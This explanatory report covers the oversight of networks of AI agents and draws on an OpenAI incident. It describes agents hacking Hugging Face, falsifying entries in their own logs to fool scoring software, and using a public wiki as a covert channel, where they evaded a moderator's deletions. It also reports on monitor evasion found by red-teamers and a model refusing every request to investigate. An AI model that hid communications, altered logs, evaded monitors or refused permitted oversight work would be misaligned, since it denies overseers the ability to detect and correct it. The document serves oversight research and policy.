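The intrusion came to light through an alert on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts on OpenAI's systems, not because someone read the agents' messages. At first nothing tied the alert to Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Matching the two companies' records identified the attackers.

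### Did any agent tell a person?

Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search about 1,300 traces for agents that considered alerting people to what was happening. They found between three and six genuine examples, less than 0.5% of the traces, and none of those agents went on to alert anyone.

The reasons were fairly mundane. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user" and didn't look for a way to reach anyone. Some posted their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the right authority to decide.

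The classifier may have missed cases. A similar search for deception missed agents that were falsifying parts of their own logs. Still, reporting would be common only if the true count were far higher. The agents in Avalon-M1's simulated version of the incident had a clear way to alert staff and often used it early in training, so the lack of an obvious way to do so may partly explain why reports were rare in the real incident. An overseer can't assume that one agent in a thousand will speak up merely because many of them know something is wrong.

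### How long would it take to read the record?

If each of the 70,000 messages had 30 words, the board would contain 2.1 million words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 146 hours to read them. The three investigators spent six days on site. At eight hours a day, they had 144 hours between them, so reading every message once would have taken all three of them the whole visit.

The traces are far longer, many of them running to millions of tokens. The table is based on an assumed average of two million tokens per trace, three quarters of a word per token, and 400 words per page of AI-written analysis.

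| Material | Amount | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | 70,000 | 146 hours |
| Traces | 1,300 | 135,000 hours, or about 68 working years |
| The investigators' AI-written analysis | At least 1,000 pages | 28 hours |

The investigators needed the traces because the messages were hard to interpret on their own. The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the board, and at first they thought it meant a stage in a large project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the main coordinator. They never worked out some of the agents' other private terms.

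The investigators also had to find out how much of the record they had. OpenAI gave them about 80 traces at first and some 200 more during the first visit. The investigators then picked messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Later checks suggested that the traces covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, they traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had produced them.

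With the fuller set, the investigators found that at least 96 traces, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring software, not people. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot, and a log is weaker evidence if the agents it describes can change it.

### What machine readers can do

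A machine can read the messages cheaply. The 2.1 million words come to about 2.8 million tokens. At $50 per million, the price used earlier for tokens a model writes, one pass would cost $140. Tokens a model reads usually cost less, so the actual cost would probably be lower. A person paid $60 an hour to read the same messages would cost $8,750.

Speed is an even bigger advantage. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through 1,300 traces of two million tokens each would take less than seven minutes, so an investigator with a new question can have a machine search the whole record again. Wijk and colleagues ran 12 such searches across the full set, and they say a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI.

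The agents also wrote candidly enough that a monitor would have had a good chance of catching them. They often noted that they were cheating or working outside their task, and rarely discussed hiding anything from people. OpenAI later ran the reviewer from its commercial coding tool on traces from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace tested. The company also says its newer monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

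These tests show that a machine could recognize the warning signs. They are weaker evidence that one would catch future incidents, because OpenAI ran them after it knew what to look for. Paging the security team earlier might also have achieved little by itself, since on-call staff had already seen a warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

### How machine readers go wrong

The AI investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Even so, Wijk and colleagues describe the agents that did the analysis as "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but both the evidence and the agents' explanations of it were hard to follow.

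Some errors came from AI reviewers adopting the perspective of the agents they were investigating. During the attack, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that reviewed the trace didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI recheck the trace, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission, which it treated as a kind of permission under the attackers' own rules.

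The investigators' AI was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Copies of one model may share blind spots, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, although they found no case where the model did.

Machine reading also created more for people to read. The investigators didn't have time to study the results of three of the 12 searches in any depth, including those for large joint projects and team structures. The agents' reports were long, and the most important findings were often hard to spot. Even a perfect machine reader would have to select the few pages an overseer most needs to read.

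### A record that nobody knew to read

On 4 September 2026, four researchers reported that a separate group of OpenAI's agents, working on timed web research tasks, had also been using public websites as message boards. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traces the activity on one of these sites, DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Agents began posting there on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, mostly to share answers.

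The wiki had been almost inactive, with about 20 edits over the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents had given themselves, though one agent may have used several.

A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began to delete them. Agents later saw that the moderator was deleting in alphabetical order, and they made backup pages with names beginning with "ZZZ". The moderator could read every message but could not find out how many agents were writing them or who could switch them off.

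Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers noticed visits to the site linked to OpenAI shortly before the activity stopped, and inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it and hasn't said when it first knew.

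The messages had been on a public website for more than three months before the researchers described them. The researchers found the messages by looking for places where an agent with restricted web access might be able to write, using another company's AI to suggest where to search. Once they knew which site to check, its edit history was detailed enough for them to rebuild deleted pages.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites. One of the original researchers told Fortune (2026) that the agents had "tried a variety of venues". In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects agents to set up their own channels more often as they become more capable. A monitor that reads every message on the approved channel would miss messages sent through these other sites and channels.

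### Can AI work out what happened?

MessageBoardAuditBench, a test based on the wiki's records, measures how well AI could have done the researchers' job. It checks for 38 findings from the human report, all of which a reader could discover in the records. Twelve models received the records and little more than an instruction to find out what had happened and why. Each model had ten minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report of up to 3,000 words. Most of the score depended on how many findings the report covered, and 30% on how well its summary conveyed the main story.

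| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

More time often raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra gained six points when it could write a longer report, so its shorter reports had left out things it had found. Wijk and colleagues' analysis agents also left out things they had found.

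Some models wouldn't do the work. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and the software switched from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8 partway through several runs, so the top score reflects both models. Developers train models to be careful with material about hacking, but an overseer may need a model to read that material.

OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company's internal tests. The records were then changed to point to Anthropic, to check whether the models were being loyal to OpenAI. On average, they remained about as reluctant to blame an AI company, which suggests a general weakness rather than loyalty.

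A score of 50% means that the model missed much of what the human researchers had thought important, not that half of what it wrote was false. Another AI did the grading, and a model would get no credit for a discovery the researchers had missed. The test is easier than a real investigation in one respect, because its creators supplied the records. Wijk and colleagues made some of their biggest advances by noticing that their records were incomplete and asking for more.

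An overseer who relied on a single report from any of these models would have missed much of what happened, though newer models may already do better.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Investigators start reading the logs once they know something has gone wrong, but a monitor has to read every message on ordinary days too, when almost all of them are harmless.

Suppose a network sends a million messages a day, which is realistic for a large one, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 736,000. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, checking them takes 50 hours, or full-time work for seven people.

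Now suppose 100 of the million messages are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them.

| Harmless messages flagged | False alarms a day | Time to check them | Share of all flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 hours | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 hours | 47% |

With the 0.1% monitor, 11 of every 12 flags are false, which makes it tempting for reviewers to stop checking them carefully. The company could set the monitor to flag only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more of the harmful ones.

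A second monitor can help by rechecking the flags. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and drops 90% of the false ones, 181 are left, which one person could check in about nine hours. The reduction depends on the second monitor making different mistakes from the first.

Having the monitor judge whole conversations may also help. At 50 messages per conversation, a million messages make 20,000 conversations, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only 20 false flags. Each might take ten minutes to check instead of three, but checking all 20 would then take only a little over three hours. The monitor could also catch a plan that no single message reveals. But it may be less accurate with 50 messages than with one.

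Monitors catch large incidents much more easily than small ones. If agents send 10,000 messages about an attack and the monitor recognises one in 100, people still get 100 warnings. If two agents settle a fraudulent payment in one message, the same monitor will miss it 99% of the time. The OpenAI incident involved 1,200 agents, so it is a poor guide to whether monitors can catch a deal that two agents make in a few messages.

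### What should people read?

John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom treated a manager's attention as the scarce resource in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (1991). Everyone in their model shares the firm's goal, as in team theory. Managers divide resources among the units below them, but each can learn only so much about those units before deciding. Together, several managers can take in more information than any one of them could, but none of them sees all of it.

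Managers should therefore focus where learning more would most improve a decision, which may not be where mistakes are most common. Suppose a finance director can check 160 flags a day, but the monitor raises 1,000, of two kinds.

| | Routine orders | Payments to new suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 840 | 160 |
| Share that are real | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss prevented by catching one | $500 | $20,000 |
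| Average value of checking one flag | $10 | $100 |

A director who checks flags at random prevents losses of about $3,900 a day. One who checks only payments to new suppliers prevents $16,000. If the monitor lists the flags most likely to be real first, the director spends all day on routine orders and prevents $1,600. The monitor would look more accurate, because more of the flags the director opened would be real.

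The director should still check some routine orders, because the figures in the table may change. Replacing ten of the 160 checks with checks on randomly chosen routine orders costs $900 a day in this example and shows roughly whether mistakes in routine orders have become more common. Random checks are much less useful for finding rare problems that the monitor has missed. If the monitor fails to flag ten harmful messages a day among a million, a person who reads 160 at random each day would find one about every 20 months.

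The OpenAI incident suggests which agents overseers could have focused on. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Someone who watched only the agents that had been stuck for a long time would have seen much of the trouble while reading a small part of the record. OpenAI calculated these figures afterwards, but the test's designers had already warned that many of the tasks might be impossible.

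When people divide up the work of oversight, someone has to combine what they find. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, the on-call staff learned of it in June, and others dealt with the damaged package store in July. Each group knew part of what had happened. Seven people who each check a seventh of the flags could likewise miss a pattern unless someone compares their findings.

### What OpenAI monitors now

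After the incident, OpenAI extended its AI monitors to the training and testing of its most advanced models as well as its staff's use of coding agents. The monitors examine agents' reasoning, actions and the order of those actions. OpenAI wants to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. As of August 2026, the company aimed to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that outside testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July.

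The new rule for responding to alerts may matter as much as the wider coverage. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody responds.

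A rule like this makes false alarms more disruptive. If ten serious alerts turn out to be false each day and each stops an experiment for half an hour, the company loses five hours of experiment time a day. Staff under pressure to finish a test may then be quicker to call an alert false.

The monitors also depend on what models write down. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. The agents in July were easier to detect because they described their plans openly, which later models may not do.

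### Who is allowed to read it?

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from the last week. It left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how the company handled the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text, and they praise the company for inviting them back with more data.

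Critics say this is too little independence. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

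The researchers who studied the wiki faced no such limits, because the agents had left their messages on a public website. The researchers had no access to the agents' traces, though, so they could read the messages but not the reasoning behind them.

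## Which safeguards keep an agent network open to oversight, and what do they cost?

AI monitors can flag a worrying message for a person, but the person may not understand it, or may see it only after the order has gone out. Other safeguards can fill some of these gaps, but none of them meets all four requirements of oversight, so a company would have to combine several.

| Safeguard | A record exists | It reaches a person | The person can understand it | It arrives in time |
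|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of consequential actions | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Required explanations | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Recording shared files | Yes | – | – | – |
| Random audits | – | For a sample | – | Rarely |
| Rewards for reporting | – | Yes | – | Sometimes |
| Limits on messages, speed or team size | – | Partly | – | Yes |

### Approval for consequential actions

Under an approval rule, software holds certain actions until a person agrees to them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes this for large networks of agents. The agents would stay in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet and real financial systems. People would check payments, messages to outsiders and code execution before any of these affected the outside world.

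Approval works only if it covers few enough actions for a person to consider each one. Suppose a company's agents place 2,000 orders a day, 60 of them above $50,000. A finance director who spends three minutes on each order can consider those 60 in three hours, but would need 100 hours to consider all 2,000. Agents can work on other orders while they wait, so approval delays only work that depends on a pending order.

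A fixed threshold is easy to get around. Agents could buy $180,000 worth of laptops in four orders of $45,000, and the director would see none of them. This could happen without any intent to evade, because agents scored on speed could learn that small orders go through faster. The company could apply the threshold to each supplier's total orders over a week instead. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep just below any fixed limit, so they recommend hidden limits that change.

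The person may also stop paying attention. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the software needed for approval, which they call an oversight layer. One part detects when an agent needs outside intervention, and the other lets someone reject the action or give the agent more information. They warn that people may ignore flags that are too frequent or complicated, and that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. A company can test its reviewers by including a few orders that they should refuse.

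Some actions don't need approval in advance because the company can undo them. Chan and colleagues suggest building rollbacks, mechanisms that void or reverse what an agent has done, such as a mistaken change to staff pay. The director can then focus on actions that nobody can reverse.

### Explanations in plain language

A company can also require agents to explain their decisions in ordinary language or in an agreed format. At the token price used earlier, an explanation of about 75 words costs half a cent to write, so explaining all 2,000 orders costs $10 a day. Reading a day's explanations would take a person 11 hours, so it makes sense to require one for every order and read only those that matter.

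This would add little to the cost of even a very large network. Attaching such an explanation to each of the 2.7 million messages sent by OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents would have added about $13,500 to a bill of roughly $6.5 million at public prices. The delay might matter more, because an agent waiting for a message would also have to wait for the explanation.

An agent can write a clear explanation that leaves out its real reason. To test for this, the company can change the fact the agent cited and run the agent again. Suppose the agent says it chose supplier B because B delivers in five days. If it still chooses B when the delivery time is 25 days, speed probably didn't decide the choice. Each test requires an extra run, and because language models choose words partly at random, the company may need several runs to be sure.

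A further complication with agreed formats is that agents can settle on them among themselves. Chan and colleagues describe a protocol by Marro and others in which agents negotiate in natural language and then switch to a more efficient structured format. An overseer who kept only the later messages would lose the conversation that explained how to read them. The company could let agents choose from a list of formats that people already know, or require them to file a key to any new format before using it.

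### Recording files as well as messages

The purchasing agent might save a list of suppliers that the inventory agent opens five minutes later, just before placing an order. A log of messages would show no contact between them. Destefanis and Aste solved this problem by treating files as members of the network. Their software logged the time and size each time an agent sent a message, wrote to a file or read one. An investigator can follow those events from the order back to the list, even if the agent that wrote the list has since shut down.

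A company could also record file access in the storage system itself, which would capture the files agents open by typing commands. The researchers' log missed these. But ordinary software opens files constantly, so the storage system's log would be much larger, and most of it would have nothing to do with coordination.

Someone could also alter the log afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a ledger that allows additions but no changes. Software calculates a short fingerprint from each entry and stores it in the next one. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501. This doesn't stop an agent from recording something false, as some did in the July incident. A company that controls the whole ledger could also hide an edit by recalculating every later fingerprint, unless an outsider already held a recent one. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference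 between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, argues that most agents' logs are the operator's own account of events, so a regulator who relies on them has to trust the operator.

Even a complete and accurate log may not show which agent caused a failure. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

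### Random audits

Agents can't avoid review by staying below a threshold if a person picks decisions to read at random. Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions a day and each has a 1% chance of an audit. If 100 of the decisions are bad, the chance of auditing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If only ten are bad, the chance is less than 10%.

The auditor also has to recognise a bad decision when they read it. If the auditor recognises 70% of the bad decisions they read, the chance of catching any particular one is 0.7%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls from 63% to about 50%.

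| Bad decisions a day | Sample of 1% includes one | Auditor finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time a day for that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 4.2% | 21 hours |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 37% | 185 hours |
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% | Not possible | – |

The reading times assume three minutes per decision, so the 1% sample takes five hours. In the last row, even an auditor who read everything would find the bad decision only 70% of the time.

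Audits are better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If agents make ten bad decisions every day, an auditor who reads a random 1% of decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one within 30 days. A single fraudulent payment gives the auditor only one chance, and the money has usually gone by the time of the audit.

An auditor should also sample decisions rather than single messages, and read every message and file behind each decision. The two agents in the laptop example agreed on the purchase in six messages. An auditor who drew 1% of messages would have a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six and practically no chance of seeing them all.

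Developers could use audits in training to discourage agents from hiding shortcuts. To deter an agent with a 0.7% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than 140 times the gain from the shortcut. Auditing half the decisions in training would lower that to about three times the gain. Machines could do most of the reading for these audits, because the developer knows which training tasks contain a trap.

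### Rewards for reporting to people

Agents that can reach a person may still not do so. Zarov and colleagues found persistent declines in reporting to people in two of three test scenarios, and they plan to try rewarding such reports in training.

The reward has to depend on whether the report was justified, or agents would learn to report everything. Suppose an agent gains one point for a justified report and loses a quarter of a point for a false alarm. It does best to report whenever it estimates the chance of a real problem at above 20%, where the expected gain (0.2 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 0.25). A developer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the penalty, but agents will also leave more possible problems unreported.

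Reports also take up people's time, especially if agents misjudge how likely a problem is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks involve a real problem. If agents report 70% of those and 0.5% of the rest, people receive about 570 reports, of which only 12% involve a real problem. Checking them all, at about three minutes each, takes more than 28 hours.

The shared reward that Zarov and colleagues used in training creates another difficulty. If one agent reported a problem while eight urged it not to, a shared reward would reinforce the urging as well as the report. Rewarding the reporting agent separately would avoid this, but might encourage agents to compete to report first.

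Agents may also learn to recognise test scenarios and report problems only in those. A developer could check for this by testing agents on situations unlike those in training. An agent might also let a problem grow because reporting it later brings a larger reward, which a developer could discourage by rewarding early reports more. Nobody has yet shown that such rewards produce reliable reporting in ordinary work.

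### Limits on messages, speed and team size

Davenport would outlaw large swarms of agents. He cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people manage shared resources. The paper identifies ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing a shared resource. It relies on agents to monitor each other, but says nobody has worked out how. Davenport thinks people have to do the monitoring and can't do it if there are too many agents.

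A less drastic option is to slow a network down when something looks wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which are somewhat like trading halts but take effect in stages. One might be triggered when messages between agents suddenly increase, or when a group of agents takes over a large share of the computing power. The software would first slow the fastest agents or charge them more to communicate, and in a serious case would pause all non-essential activity. Agents would return to full speed once somebody had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

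To stop a network safely, an operator has to find all the work agents have passed to other agents and be able to restart it if the stop was a mistake. A proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026).

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on interactions between agents, to discourage them from flooding each other with requests. A tax of one cent per message would have cost OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents $27,000, or 0.4% of the bill at public prices. It would deter pointless messages but hardly affect useful ones. In the earlier example, a tax would have to raise the price of a direct message twentyfold to make the two ordering agents go back through the finance director. As that example showed, requiring them to copy the director on their messages would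 keep the director informed at lower cost.

A limit on messages strict enough for a person to read them all would slow the agents drastically. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 625 days of nonstop reading to get through the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages, while the agents finished in 88 hours. Agents might also respond to a limit by writing fewer but longer messages or leaving notes in shared files. The message board in the July incident was in a store of software packages, so a limit on approved messaging tools wouldn't have slowed it.

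The main objection to limiting team size is that it gives up the benefits of parallel work. In the experiments by Zarov and colleagues, letting the chief agent hire eight specialists raised the score on a difficult test of mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39%. Across 12 tests, teams scored about the same on average as a single agent that used as many tokens, but took about a third of the time. The teams didn't help on coding tests, and a single agent that worked for longer achieved about four fifths of the overall improvement.

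These teams had at most nine agents, so Davenport's suggested limit of fewer than ten would allow them. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better argument against the limit. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, ten agents would need ten years to do the same work. That probably overstates the delay, since the agents duplicated some work and explored many dead ends, but a small team would still have taken far longer.

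A size limit would also be hard to enforce. A company could run 10,000 agents as 1,112 separate teams of nine or fewer and let them share results through a website. It could also put the same computing power into one larger model, which might be harder to oversee. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single system that is equally capable, because regulators can set rules for what agents exchange but can't easily see what happens inside a model.

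Companies sometimes slow down for the sake of safety. MINT Research reports that after the July incident, two OpenAI staff members said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A competitor that doesn't slow down may gain an advantage, which is one reason to apply limits to every company.

### Agents from different companies

A single operator can impose all these safeguards within one company. They are harder to apply when the company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. Developers have created shared protocols for such exchanges, including Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. Chan and colleagues note that A2A sends messages over HTTP, the system that web browsers use. HTTP doesn't keep a copy of the messages it delivers, so any lasting record depends on the software that each company runs.

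The purchasing company might therefore have a record of every message but not of why the supplier's agent raised its price. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the research institute Mila who also works at Microsoft, says current mechanisms don't let providers reconstruct which agents took part in an exchange. She wants companies to keep structured logs of these interactions as standard practice, with more detail for riskier ones.

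Each company might also find nothing wrong with its own agent. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two models wrote software with security flaws in under 3% of cases when they worked separately, but in 43% when researchers combined them.

Chan and colleagues would give each running agent an identifier, which could link it to its owner and to any helpers it starts. Tomašev and colleagues would require a verified legal owner for every agent before it could trade. An identifier might have helped the moderator of the German wiki find out who was running the agents there, but only if the site could have demanded one. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to pick targets. Separate channels for agents would let a website shut agents out during an incident without blocking its human visitors.

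These measures are useful only if many companies adopt them, while a single company can benefit from approval software and rollbacks immediately. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safer agents will lose customers because their checks add cost and delay, and suggest certificates that let such agents charge more. But certificates can be misleading, as Chan and colleagues show with the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. The websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its seal.

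Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that people will never see most dealings between agents with different owners. He proposes giving different institutions different powers over these dealings, as markets do. He also asks whether someone harmed by the outcome could reach a person with the authority to put it right, which none of these technical measures guarantees.

### What EU law requires

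The EU's AI Act sets rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the old and new dates.

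| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The logging rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and follow its operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems. Companies that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*.

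Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents, but a message could still count as an event that must be logged if it helps reveal a risk. The draft guidelines make this more likely for messages within a single system. Suppose one agent reads job applications, another scores them and a third ranks the candidates. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines would treat such linked agents as one system, apart from separable components that do only procedural or preparatory work. Messages between the three could then fall under the logging rule. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

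Agents from separate companies are harder to oversee. The Act requires providers to analyse how their high-risk systems interact with others, but Nugteren points out that each provider sees only its own part, and the Act gives them no way to combine their findings. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk categories.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*). Under the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, an overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override it, and bring the system to a safe stop. That would be difficult if the output depended on messages in a private code or in vectors, though the article doesn't require agents to write to each other in plain language.

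Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of this duty on providers and doesn't adequately address how system design and working conditions cause the bias. A director with 2,000 orders to approve in a day could understand automation bias and still not have time to read them.

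Much of the practical detail is still to come. The Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, noted in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that a European technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development that December. The standard could specify that logs include agents' messages to each other and the files they share. But it wouldn't necessarily help the finance director in the laptop example, because buying office equipment isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses.
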